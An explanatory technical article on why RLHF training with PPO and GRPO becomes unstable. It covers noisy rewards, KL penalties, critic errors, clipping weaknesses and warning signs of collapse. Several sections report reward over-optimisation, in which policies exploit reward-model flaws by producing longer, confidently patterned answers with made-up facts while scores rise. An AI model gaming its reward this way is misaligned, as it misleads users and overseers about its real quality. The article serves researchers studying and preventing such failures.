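# Stability of policy-gradient training in RLHF under noisy rewards and gradients

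## How does RLHF update a model, and where does noise enter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to give answers that people prefer. The model writes responses to prompts, a second model trained on human judgements scores them, and an optimiser changes the first model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The process then repeats with the updated model. Each update follows an estimate of the policy gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises the expected score. This estimate is always somewhat wrong because the scores contain errors and each batch holds only a few of the responses the model could have written. Some developers also deliberately add random noise to the gradient to protect the privacy of the people whose data they train on. Stability concerns whether training still works despite these errors, and at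 what settings.

RLHF took its familiar form at OpenAI, where Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. Contract labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. For two responses to the same prompt, the first response's number minus the second's represents the log odds that a labeller prefers the first. The team then trained the language model against this reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that OpenAI researchers had published in 2017.

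Developers now often run RLHF late in a sequence of several training stages. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that puts RLHF last, after stages with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer and no reward model is needed. They put it last because a preference score is easier to game, so training should spend less time optimising it. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports a similar order for an NVIDIA model. The scorer has also changed, much more than the training loop around it. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a generative reward model, which is a large language model that compares the responses to each prompt in pairs.

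### One training iteration

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, π. It has weights θ and defines a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning.

An iteration starts with a batch of prompts, typically 256 to 1,024 of them by the ranges that Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, gives for common set-ups. The policy writes responses by drawing one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time from its own distribution. The reward model gives each finished response a score r(x, y). The trainer then subtracts a penalty:

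R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The fraction compares how likely the response is under the policy and under the reference model. Its logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, hence the name "KL penalty". The weight β sets the strength of the penalty, and Lambert gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.1. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. In code, the logarithm is split into a sum over tokens. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each token usually receives its own share of the penalty, while the reward model's score is applied only at the end of the response.

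Whether a score of 3 is good depends on what the policy usually gets on that prompt. The advantage A_t measures how much the reward from token t onwards exceeds what was expected. In PPO the expected reward comes from a critic, a second network of about the policy's size that predicts the remaining reward at each token. The simplest estimate of the advantage is the reward that followed minus the critic's prediction. Most implementations instead use generalised advantage estimation, which replaces part of the observed reward with the critic's later predictions. A parameter λ controls the mixture, from 1, where the estimate relies on observed rewards and is noisy, to 0, where it relies heavily on the critic and is biased by the critic's errors. λ is usually set to 0.95.

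With advantages in hand, the trainer can estimate the policy gradient:

g = average over t of [ A_t · ∇ log π(y_t | s_t) ]

Here y_t is the token at position t, s_t is the prompt plus the tokens before it, and ∇ log π(y_t | s_t) is the direction in weight space that makes y_t more likely. The weights move in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The update is θ ← θ + α g, where α is the learning rate, commonly between 0.000001 and 0.000005.

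Writing responses is expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO keeps track of this with the probability ratio ρ_t, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it, and maximises

average over t of min( ρ_t A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − κ, 1 + κ) A_t )

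The clip function limits the ratio to the range from 1 − κ to 1 + κ, setting any value outside it to the nearest endpoint. (Most papers write ε for κ, which is usually 0.1 or 0.2.) A token stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio rises above 1 + κ if its advantage is positive, or falls below 1 − κ if its advantage is negative, because its term in the objective no longer changes with the ratio. If the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps the unclipped term, so the gradient can still correct it. Clipping is meant to keep the policy inside a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the update to be reliable, but it does not guarantee this.

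Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested the idea on seven simulated robots, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with κ = 0.2 and at least 0.62 for every version with some limit. With no limit, it was −0.39, worse than random. The evidence is limited, because one robot accounts for the negative average and the networks were tiny, but it does show that reusing a batch without a limit can ruin training.

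Ratio clipping and the KL penalty both discourage the policy from moving too far, but they use different reference points. Clipping compares the policy with the one that generated the current batch, which changes at every iteration, while the KL penalty compares it with the reference model, which in the standard set-up stays fixed for the whole run.

Many developers have dropped the critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of G responses to each prompt from the policy. The advantage of response i is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response gets the same advantage. The usual implementation keeps PPO's ratio clipping but moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the objective as a separate term. GRPO saves the memory a critic would use, but its baseline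 is less accurate. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) states that the baseline's error shrinks only as 1/√G. When all the responses in a group are about equally good, dividing by the standard deviation also inflates the small score differences that remain, which may be mostly error.

### A policy with two responses

Suppose a policy can give only two responses, A and B, to a single prompt. Its one weight, θ, determines the probability of A, which is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). θ starts at 0, so both responses have probability 0.5. The reference model is identical to this starting policy, so the KL penalty starts at zero. The reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0, and the critic correctly predicts the expected reward of 0.5. The learning rate is 0.4, far above any value used in practice, to make the change visible.

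The policy samples A. The advantage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The slope of log π(A) with respect to θ is one minus the probability of A, also 0.5. So θ rises by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the probability of A goes from 0.5 to 0.525. The probability ratio is 1.05, within a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

Had the policy sampled B, the advantage and the slope would both have been −0.5, and θ would again have risen by 0.1. With a perfect critic, the update here is the same whichever response is sampled. With raw scores and no critic, sampling A moves θ by 0.2 and sampling B leaves it unchanged. The average is still 0.1, but neither step matches it. A baseline is meant to reduce this variation. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a short proof that subtracting any quantity that does not depend on the sampled action leaves the expected gradient unchanged, while it can cut the variance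 considerably.

The KL penalty takes effect once the policy moves away from the reference policy, π_ref. When A's probability is 0.525 and β = 0.5, the penalty lowers A's score by about 0.024. The penalty grows as A's probability rises, until it balances A's lead in reward. Srivastava and Aggarwal give the general balance point as a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), which here puts A's probability at 0.88.

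### Three places where noise enters

Noise enters the reward partly through disagreement among labellers. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of labellers, the models predicted a fifth group's preferences 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. Some of the shortfall reflects real differences in taste, but the optimiser receives a single number either way.

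*Learning to Present* (2026), on training a model to make slides, treats each score as the true reward plus a normally distributed error with mean zero. Under that assumption, the gradient is still correct on average, but learning becomes unreliable once the error is larger than the spread in true reward among the responses being compared. The assumption suits a language-model judge whose score for the same response varies between calls. It suits a conventional reward model less well, because such a model gives the same response the same wrong score every time. Its errors can cancel only across different responses, and only if they aren't biased in one direction.

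Sampling adds noise to the gradient because each batch contains only a few hundred prompts from a large set and, for each prompt, a handful of the vast number of possible responses. Lambert estimates that this noise is orders of magnitude greater than in supervised learning. The variance is proportional to 1/N for a batch of N samples, so halving the typical error requires a batch four times as large. Lambert considers larger batches one of the least resource-intensive ways to stabilize RLHF.

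Gradient variance also depends on how the responses are spread across prompts. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) reports an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, using data for training reasoning models, that held the total number of responses fixed and varied the number of distinct prompts. Gradient variance was higher with fewer prompts, and the effect was largest when the training data were diverse. The experiment measured variance with a proxy taken from the optimiser's internal state, which is good enough to compare two conditions. GRPO's large groups therefore have a drawback when the total number of responses is fixed, because they leave fewer distinct prompts.

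A 500-token response gets a single score, and when the critic is weak, nearly all 500 advantages share that score's sign. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) identifies this as a structural source of high variance, because training makes a good sentence in a bad answer less likely along with the rest.

**Deliberate noise.** Trainers can add random noise to the gradient at every step to provide differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one record changes the distribution of outcomes only slightly. This noise is the easiest of the three kinds to reason about because it has mean zero and the trainer chooses its size in advance. The method also clips gradients, scaling large ones down to a fixed norm, which can shift the average gradient.

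### Errors that average out and errors that do not

The most important distinction for stability is between variance and bias. Suppose that in the two-response example, A's score is 1 plus an error of either +2 or −2, with equal chance. A sample of A then moves θ by +0.5 or −0.3, and the probability of A rises to 0.62 or falls to 0.43. Both steps are far from the noise-free step of 0.1, but they still average to 0.1, so the error adds variance without bias. A bigger batch or a smaller learning rate therefore brings the policy back to roughly the path it would follow without noise.

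Suppose instead that the reward model adds 2 to B's score every time, perhaps because B is longer. The critic adapts and predicts 1.5. Every sample, whether A or B, then moves θ by −0.1. The run doesn't look noisy, but more data only strengthens the preference for the wrong answer. The policy shifts toward B until the KL penalty stops it, with A at a probability of 0.12.

Zero-mean error can still do harm, because the policy generates its own future data. Suppose a run of unlucky steps carries θ to −10. The policy now writes A about once in 22,000 attempts, so training provides almost no evidence that A is better. The average update, which was 0.1 at the start, falls to about a thousandth of that, even with the KL penalty pushing θ in the right direction. The errors average out only if individual steps are small enough to keep θ in a range where the policy can still learn.

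The KL penalty can add noise to the gradient because the trainer has to estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared four ways of estimating it on mathematics problems, with verifiable rewards rather than human feedback. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient on average, and those runs were stable. Putting the same log-ratio into the objective and differentiating it gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty contributes only noise. With that method, Qwen2.5-7B became unstable at β = 0.1 and β = 1, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was unstable at every β tested except 0.1, although one would expect both to train as if β were zero.

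The other two variants used a different formula, which is popular because its estimate of the divergence has lower variance. Both had biased gradients. Training collapsed when the formula was subtracted from the reward, but it was stable when the formula was placed in the objective, as is usual in GRPO. Bias in the gradient therefore does not by itself predict collapse, and the direction of the bias seems to matter.

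### Collapse, over-optimisation and slow learning

Papers use the word "instability" for very different outcomes. In a collapse, reward or output quality falls and does not recover, and the model often produces degenerate text. In over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls, because the optimiser is successfully pursuing a faulty target. In slow learning, the gradient points the right way on average, but each step contains so much noise that progress is small. A reward curve is enough to reveal most collapses, but detecting over-optimisation requires a separate measure of quality, such as fresh human ratings, because the reward keeps rising.

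KL divergence from the reference model is only an indirect sign of over-optimisation, because a policy can move far from the reference while improving. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) reports RLHF runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in which GRPO's KL divergence grew from about 0.25 to 0.74 over 400 iterations, while PPO's levelled off near 0.43. The paper calls this growth a textbook signature of over-optimisation. It also attributes the growth to the lack of a reference anchor, so the difference between the two methods probably reflects the KL penalty more than GRPO itself.

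Noise and over-optimisation need different remedies, so it matters which one is causing the problem. Lambert notes that PPO plateaus often come from noisy loss estimates and go away with more samples. In an over-optimised run, more samples would reduce the noise in gradients that point towards the wrong target, and the policy would reach that target sooner.

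## What has been observed when PPO training collapses?

Published accounts of reinforcement learning mostly cover successful runs, as Verma points out in *What Broke & Why* (2026). Two papers from 2023 are exceptions, and they describe collapses that look almost opposite. In one, the reward-model score rose while the answers got worse. In the other, the score fell suddenly and never recovered. A 2026 study of much smaller models also reports failures caused by software and number formats.

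### Scores that rose while answers got worse

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model with PPO and recorded how training failed. The policy started from a model the team had fine-tuned on a million example instructions. The prompts were 20,000 requests for help and 8,000 queries meant to test harmlessness. Each iteration sampled 128 responses and trained on them in batches of 32. The policy's learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the lowest rate Lambert calls typical, so an unusually high learning rate doesn't explain the failure.

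With a plain version of PPO, the training loss stabilised and the reward rose, but human raters and GPT-4 found no matching improvement in the policy's answers over the starting model's. The policy had learned a few patterns that the reward model overrated, which Zheng and colleagues call "pattern collapse". This is a form of over-optimisation, and it also counts as a collapse once the answers are permanently worse.

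Neither the loss nor the reward, the two curves that a developer would normally check, gave any warning. Three other quantities did change when the reward and the human judgements came apart:

- The KL divergence from the reference model grew.
- The average response became longer.
- Perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain the policy is about the text it writes, so a low value means that it produces its favourite patterns with great confidence.

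After the collapse, the distribution of rewards on a fixed set of held-out prompts also grew a long tail, which the average reward does not show. The distribution had kept the same shape while training was stable.

The longer responses probably reflect a flaw in the reward model. In the Chinese test pairs on which the reward model and the human labellers disagreed most, the response the model scored higher was notably longer and often contained made-up facts.

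These signs are of limited use as warnings. The team found them by comparing good and bad runs afterwards, and the signs changed at about the time quality and reward diverged, not clearly before. Length and perplexity also shifted early in training under every variant the team tried, including the stable ones, so a developer who stopped at the first such shift would stop good runs as well.

### What PPO-max changed

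The same team then tested whether common modifications to PPO prevented the failure. Most had little effect or only delayed it. Dividing rewards by their running standard deviation barely changed the training curves. Normalising the rewards and cutting off extreme values helped for a while, but with a cut-off of 0.3 standard deviations the metrics still drifted upwards, which the team took as a sign that pattern collapse would come later. Changing the range for ratio clipping made little difference, and different gradient clipping settings gave similar results.

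Only two modifications kept training stable for long: a KL penalty and a bonus for entropy (the spread of the policy's choices over possible next tokens). Changing one threshold by 10% was enough to make a run with the entropy bonus fail, so Zheng and colleagues recommend the KL penalty, which they tested at a weight of 0.05. They note that Anthropic had used a weight of 0.001 and seen no significant effect.

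These tests led to a recipe called PPO-max, which normalises and clips rewards using their past mean and variance, adds the KL penalty, and trains the critic for a while before updating the policy. It also clips gradients, reuses only a small store of recent responses, limits changes in the critic's loss, and mixes in some ordinary language-model training to preserve earlier abilities. A PPO-max run stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts about harm, human raters preferred the PPO-max model 62% of the time and the starting model 5% of the time; the rest were ties. On prompts asking for help, they preferred the PPO-max model 44% of the time and the starting model 30% of the time.

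PPO-max combines many changes, so its success is weak evidence for any one of them. The separate tests suggest that the KL penalty matters most. The plain PPO baseline seems to have had no such penalty, since the paper tests it as an addition. If so, the pattern collapse happened without a standard safeguard and should not be read as the normal behaviour of RLHF with PPO. The team also says it aimed for stability more than final performance.

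### Sudden drops without recovery

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is mainly about how RLHF makes models forget earlier abilities, and it compares PPO with other methods. An appendix describes the researchers' trouble using PPO to train OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. They used a KL penalty from the start and first fine-tuned the model on preferred responses to steady the training, but runs still failed. The model would suddenly refuse to answer or reply in incomplete sentences, the average response became shorter, and the reward dropped, after which the run did not recover.

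The team searched over the learning rate, the KL weight β, the batch size and the number of passes over each batch. A learning rate of 10⁻⁶ gave the best balance between learning and stability when training all the weights, and two passes worked best. Training was unstable at batch sizes of 128 and 2,048, so the team chose 512.

The failure at a batch size of 128 fits the idea that small batches give noisy gradients. The failure at 2,048 is more surprising, and Lin and colleagues don't explain it. Their "batch" may have been the number of responses collected per iteration, which the optimiser then split into groups of 32. If the groups stayed at 32, a larger batch would have meant more gradient steps before the policy generated new responses (128 steps with a batch of 2,048, against 32 with 512), without making any single step less noisy. The result would then not contradict Lambert's advice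 to use larger batches, which concerns the number of samples behind each gradient estimate.

Between 0.3 and 0.05, lowering the KL weight β raised the final reward, as theory predicts. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached its best reward and ended up worse than with β = 0.05. This pattern appeared across more than 20 independent runs, which makes it one of the better-supported observations in this literature. The 0.05 threshold may not apply to other setups, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Lambert's typical range for β extends down to 0.01, well inside the region where these runs collapsed.

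Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it, seemed more stable than full training. Lin and colleagues report that LoRA runs could reach a higher reward because the fully trained models collapsed before reaching their best. The LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times higher and made four passes over each batch instead of two. Because these settings changed along with the training method, the comparison shows that LoRA runs could succeed with aggressive settings here, but not how much of the benefit came from LoRA alone.

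The critic's loss, its error in predicting reward, rose sharply before the collapse or at the same time. Raising the critic's learning rate, lowering it, and changing it every ten batches all failed to produce a significant improvement. The team then restarted from the policy three iterations before the failure, initialised a new critic and trained only the critic for one iteration. Training still collapsed 10 to 20 iterations later, but at a much higher reward. This suggests that a bad critic contributed to the failure, though the restart also restored older policy weights and drew new responses, and either could account for some of the gain.

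A rerun can also succeed by luck. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a small Gemma 4 model, trained with a relative of GRPO and no human feedback, whose accuracy fell to zero amid spikes in the loss and gradient. When the researchers reran the training with the same random seeds, it did not collapse, and they used the second run for their results. Similarly, Lin and colleagues ran three seeds at their final PPO setting and kept the best model. Both choices are reasonable if the aim is a good model, but readers can't estimate from them how often a given setting fails.

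### Three failures in very small models

Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, applied PPO to five models with between 70 and 410 million parameters. They trained each model separately on children's stories, news and Wikipedia articles, for 250 steps in each of the 15 combinations. They trained the reward models on synthetic comparisons that no human had judged, in which the worse response was a text they had cut short, shuffled or matched to the wrong prompt.

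The models used LoRA, and some versions of the software loaded the LoRA matrices (the "adapter") frozen, so they could not be trained. The run looked normal because the policy still generated responses and the software still computed a loss, but no weights changed. Merging the existing adapter into the model and attaching a new, trainable one fixes this. This is not a collapse, but a developer could easily mistake it for very stable training.

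**Reduced precision.** Many developers store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. PPO's probability ratio depends on the difference between two log-probabilities, and when these are nearly equal, the rounding error can exceed the difference. In models below 200 million parameters, Haque and colleagues saw ratios above one million within the first few steps. For a ratio that large, the log-probabilities must differ by about 14, more than rounding a single token's value should produce, so bad updates or other computational errors presumably contributed. Haque and colleagues switched the whole PPO loop to 32-bit numbers and skipped any small batch whose average ratio exceeded 5.

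**Degenerate outputs.** A few extreme rewards could push the policy into incoherent text. The team responded by normalising rewards and clipping them at three standard deviations, skipping batches with extreme ratios, and saving the weights before each step so that they could be restored if any became infinite or undefined. Checking for infinite or undefined weights doesn't catch every failure, because a policy can produce incoherent text while all its weights are finite.

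The team tested these fixes on only one combination, the 70-million-parameter model on children's stories. With the frozen adapter, the reward changed by exactly zero. With the adapter unfrozen by hand and no reference model, the run failed in its first small batch. With every fix in place, the run completed all 250 steps, but the model did not improve, and its average reward fell slightly from 6.61 to 6.53. No run left out only the safeguards against degenerate outputs, so their separate effect is unknown.

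All 15 combinations finished training without collapsing, but reward rose by a statistically significant amount in only three. In one, it fell significantly, from 1.14 to 0.10. Every gain above 0.2 came from a model whose perplexity before PPO was below 20, and Haque and colleagues use that threshold as a rule for when PPO is worth trying. Some models below the threshold got slightly worse, so in these data low perplexity looks necessary for a gain of that size but doesn't guarantee one.

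### Reading the warning signs

Researchers have proposed many signals for catching a collapse early, but several move in different directions in different runs. Response length is the clearest example, rising for Zheng and colleagues and falling for Lin and colleagues. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with verifiable rewards, and both response length and test performance dropped from the start of training. The model scored 5.6 on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, against 41.9 after the team corrected how it trained the critic. A sharp change in response length in either direction is therefore worth watching for.

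*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a GRPO run in which entropy dropped sharply to 0.69 by step 4. At step 20, a single oversized update pushed the policy far from the reference model. From then on, all four responses to each prompt were nearly identical, so GRPO had almost no differences to learn from, and the gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector) fell from about 0.15 to 0.003. The KL term then shrank from 0.74 to 0.055, so the collapsed run would have appeared to be recovering to anyone watching only that measure.

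Entropy can also rise. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) reports surges of entropy, with duplicated sentences, in language models trained to act over several turns. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) found rising entropy in over-optimised summarisation models and falling entropy in stable ones, but they had replaced the KL penalty with a reward for entropy, which encouraged the rise. They also found that similar KL divergences accompanied severe over-optimisation in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but were harmless in models with 1 and 6.9 billion. They ran one seed per setting and describe their evidence as correlational. It seems safer to use KL as Lambert does, treating a very large value as a possible sign of a bug or a broken model.

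A drop in the spread of rewards sometimes gives early warning of collapse. *RAGEN* (2025) trained models with PPO on simple games. In a grid-navigation game, the standard deviation of the reward dropped at step 40, while the average reward held up until step 90. In a box-pushing puzzle, both fell together near step 10, so there was no warning. Spikes in the gradient norm came later and marked the point after which recovery was unlikely. *RAGEN-2* (2026) found that the spread also shrank late in training as the policy improved, so a drop does not always signal collapse. In that study, the spread had almost no correlation with entropy (−0.14) or response length (0.12), so neither can serve as a proxy for it.

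Combining several warning signs may work better. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied GRPO agents that earned extra reward for predicting what would happen next. Its alarm went off only when entropy had declined, prediction scores had reached 0.95 and episodes ran to at least 95% of the maximum length. The researchers set these thresholds using four collapsed runs. The alarm then went off 73, 53 and 13 steps before collapse in three other runs, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. This is the only rule here that was tested on collapses not used to design it, but it depends on a prediction reward that ordinary RLHF lacks.

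Most of the signs in the table are only known to correlate with collapse, because nobody tested whether changing the quantity would prevent it. KL divergence is a partial exception, since penalising it stabilised training. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that very low probability ratios on tokens with negative advantages are an early sign of collapse, but that removing those tokens from the update does not prevent it, which is evidence against a causal role.

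| Quantity | What it measures | How it moves around a collapse | Study | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score | Average score of the responses | Rises in pattern collapse; drops suddenly in other collapses | Zheng and colleagues; Lin and colleagues | Poor warning: it misleads or comes too late |
| KL divergence | Distance from the reference model | Grows | Zheng and colleagues | Penalising it helps, but Çağatan and Akgün found no safe level common to all model sizes |
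| Perplexity | Policy's uncertainty about its own text | Falls | Zheng and colleagues | Correlation; also shifts early in stable runs |
| Response length | Average number of tokens | Rises or falls sharply | Zheng and colleagues (rise); Lin and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues (fall) | Correlation |
| Critic loss | Critic's error in predicting reward | Rises before the collapse or with it | Lin and colleagues | Correlation; changing the critic's learning rate did not help |
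| Reward spread | Standard deviation of the rewards | Falls, up to 50 steps before the average reward | *RAGEN* | Correlation; no lead in one game |
| Entropy | Spread of the policy's token choices | Falls or surges | *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (fall); *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (surge) | Correlation |
| Gradient norm | Length of the gradient vector | Spikes, or falls to almost zero afterwards | *RAGEN* (spike); *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (fall) | Correlation; often confirms a collapse already under way |
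| Very low probability ratios | Tokens that the current policy has almost ruled out | Appear on tokens with negative advantages | *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* | Early sign, but not the main cause |
| Entropy, prediction score and episode length together | Whether an agent has settled into predictable behaviour | Entropy declines while the other two near their maximum | *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* | Correlation, tested on three new collapses |

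## Why does PPO's clipping not always prevent a collapse?

Ratio clipping is PPO's main protection against oversized updates, but runs still collapse with it, and Zheng, Dou and colleagues found that changing the clipping range made little difference. Clipping has at least four weaknesses that can contribute to a collapse. It doesn't limit large ratios when the advantage is negative, and it doesn't correct advantages that a poor critic got wrong. It also tends to narrow the policy's choice of tokens. Finally, it usually can't detect a mismatch between the probabilities computed by the software that generates the responses and those computed by the software that trains on them. Most of the evidence comes from math problems with verifiable rewards, usually under GRPO or a related method, so it tests these mechanisms outside RLHF.

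### No ceiling when the advantage is negative

For each token, PPO's objective keeps the smaller of the unclipped and the clipped term. With κ = 0.2, there are four cases once a ratio has left the range from 0.8 to 1.2:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Weight on the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 5 | 5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| +1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
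| −1 | 5 | −5 | −1.2 | −5 | −5 |
| −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

The weight on ∇ log π in PPO's gradient is the probability ratio times the advantage when the objective uses the unclipped term, and zero when it uses the clipped term.

PPO's clipping does not limit the gradient when the advantage is negative and the ratio is large. With an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 5, the policy has already made a good token five times as likely, and clipping sets the gradient to zero. But if the token came from a bad response and has an advantage of −1, clipping has no effect at the same ratio. The objective is −5, and the gradient is five times its normal size. This gradient correctly makes the token less likely, but it grows in proportion to the ratio, so a ratio of 1,000 would give a weight of −1,000.

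A token from a bad response can become more likely because all tokens share the same model weights. A step that favours one response can raise the same token's probability in another, and the optimiser's momentum can carry the change further. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so very large ratios occur only for rare tokens. A ratio of 5 requires an original probability of at most 0.2, and a ratio of 1,000 requires at most 0.001. Gradient clipping would shorten the resulting step, but a few such tokens would still dominate its direction.

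In *CPGD*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested whether this causes collapse. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model on about 15,600 mathematics problems, with verifiable rewards, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and no KL penalty. GRPO collapsed midway through training, with or without ratio clipping. RLOO and REINFORCE++, which also use the probability ratio but no critic, collapsed midway too. In all four runs the ratios fluctuated wildly before the collapse.

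The team then tried two repairs to GRPO, and both kept it stable. Dual clipping caps the ratio, here at 3, when the advantage is negative. With a ratio of 5 and an advantage of −1, the objective becomes −3 and the gradient becomes zero. This prevents an oversized update, but it also stops the policy from unlearning the tokens that have moved furthest in the wrong direction. Liu, Meng and colleagues warn that many updates may then have no effect.

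The other repair, policy drift, adds a penalty on the KL divergence between the policy that generated the batch and the current one. The penalty's gradient on a token is proportional to the ratio minus 1, so a ratio of 5 pulls the token's probability back towards the old policy's, whatever the sign of the advantage. The paper's own algorithm, CPGD, caps this gradient so that it can't explode too. CPGD also replaces the ratio in the main objective with its logarithm, so the weight on each gradient is just the advantage.

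With the ratio removed from the objective and no clipping, the ratios stayed under control, but responses shrank until the model sometimes wrote little more than the marker that opens its reasoning, which earned a reward for correct formatting. This version scored 0.89 across six benchmarks, on a scale where the untrained model scores 1.00. Adding clipping raised the score to 1.11, and adding policy drift as well did not change it. Drift therefore looks like a safeguard that has little downside here but doesn't improve results, while clipping remains useful even though it affected only about 1% of ratios.

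These comparisons come from one model and one dataset, and none of the runs in the stability test had the KL penalty that RLHF normally includes. Adding that penalty to CPGD lowered its score from 1.11 to 1.05. The team also made only one pass over each batch, and recommends reintroducing the ratio as a correction for multiple passes.

### Errors from the critic

Clipping limits how far an update moves a token's probability, but the advantage determines the direction. If the critic gets the sign wrong, PPO makes a bad token more likely. The limit also applies only to the current batch, because the ratio resets to 1 when the next batch starts from the updated policy. A token that gains 20% per batch becomes more than ten times as likely after 13 batches, even though clipping works as intended in each one.

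The damage a bad critic can do depends on λ, the parameter that mixes observed rewards with the critic's predictions. At λ = 1, the critic serves only as a baseline, so its errors add variance but don't change the average gradient. At the usual 0.95, the advantage also includes the critic's predictions for later positions. Those predictions depend on the token the policy chose, so errors in them can bias the gradient. When the only reward is a score at the end, its weight in the advantage of a token n places earlier is 0.95ⁿ, which is about half at 14 tokens and 0.6% at 100. For most of a 500-token response, the advantage therefore depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions.

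The critic and the policy form a feedback loop. The critic learns from the responses of past policies, so its predictions get worse when the policy changes quickly and starts writing text unlike those responses. The resulting errors in the advantages push the policy further into unfamiliar text, which becomes the critic's next training data. The critic-loss spikes that Lin and colleagues observed fit this account, as does the large improvement that Yuan and colleagues got by correcting how they trained the critic. Neither result isolates the loop's effect, though, and a policy that had started to fail for another reason would also make the critic's predictions worse.

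*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) describes reliance on a critic as PPO's main practical difficulty, because a reliable critic is hard to obtain, especially for long responses and complex tasks. Critic-free methods such as GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ compute a new baseline from each batch, so baseline errors don't carry over from earlier batches. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average for the others in its group, while REINFORCE++ normalises across the whole batch.

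Methods without a critic still need a baseline. When Liu, Meng and colleagues gave CPGD raw rewards instead of subtracting the group average, its score dropped from 1.09 to 0.85. Removing the critic also doesn't reliably prevent collapse, since GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ all collapsed in their stability test. The test did not include PPO with a critic, so it can't show whether a critic would have helped or hurt.

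### Falling entropy

Training can also stall because entropy keeps falling until the policy stops trying anything new. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found this pattern in eleven open models from four families, under three algorithms and without a KL penalty. Within 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gains. The validation score R followed entropy H closely:

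R = −a · e^H + b

where a and b are constants fitted to each run. At zero entropy the formula gives a score of b − a, so it predicts a ceiling that the run reaches by using up its entropy.

Much of the fall in entropy is a direct result of learning from the reward. Cui and colleagues trace it to tokens that are already likely and have high advantages, since raising their probability leaves less for other tokens. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, reached a compatible conclusion after training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with GRPO. They identified tokens with positive advantages as the main driver, and could control entropy by changing how much those tokens counted in the loss. They also found that entropy fell faster with less diverse data, and that more gradient steps per batch amplified whatever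 change was already under way.

PPO's upper clipping limit lowers entropy because it holds back rare tokens but not common ones. If the limit on the ratio of new to old probability is 1.2, a token with a positive advantage and a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, because its probability would have to be 1.08. A token with a positive advantage and a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, and PPO then stops raising its probability. The lower limit, 0.8, has the opposite effect. When the rare token's advantage is negative, this limit stops PPO from pushing its probability below 0.008, so the token can still be sampled.

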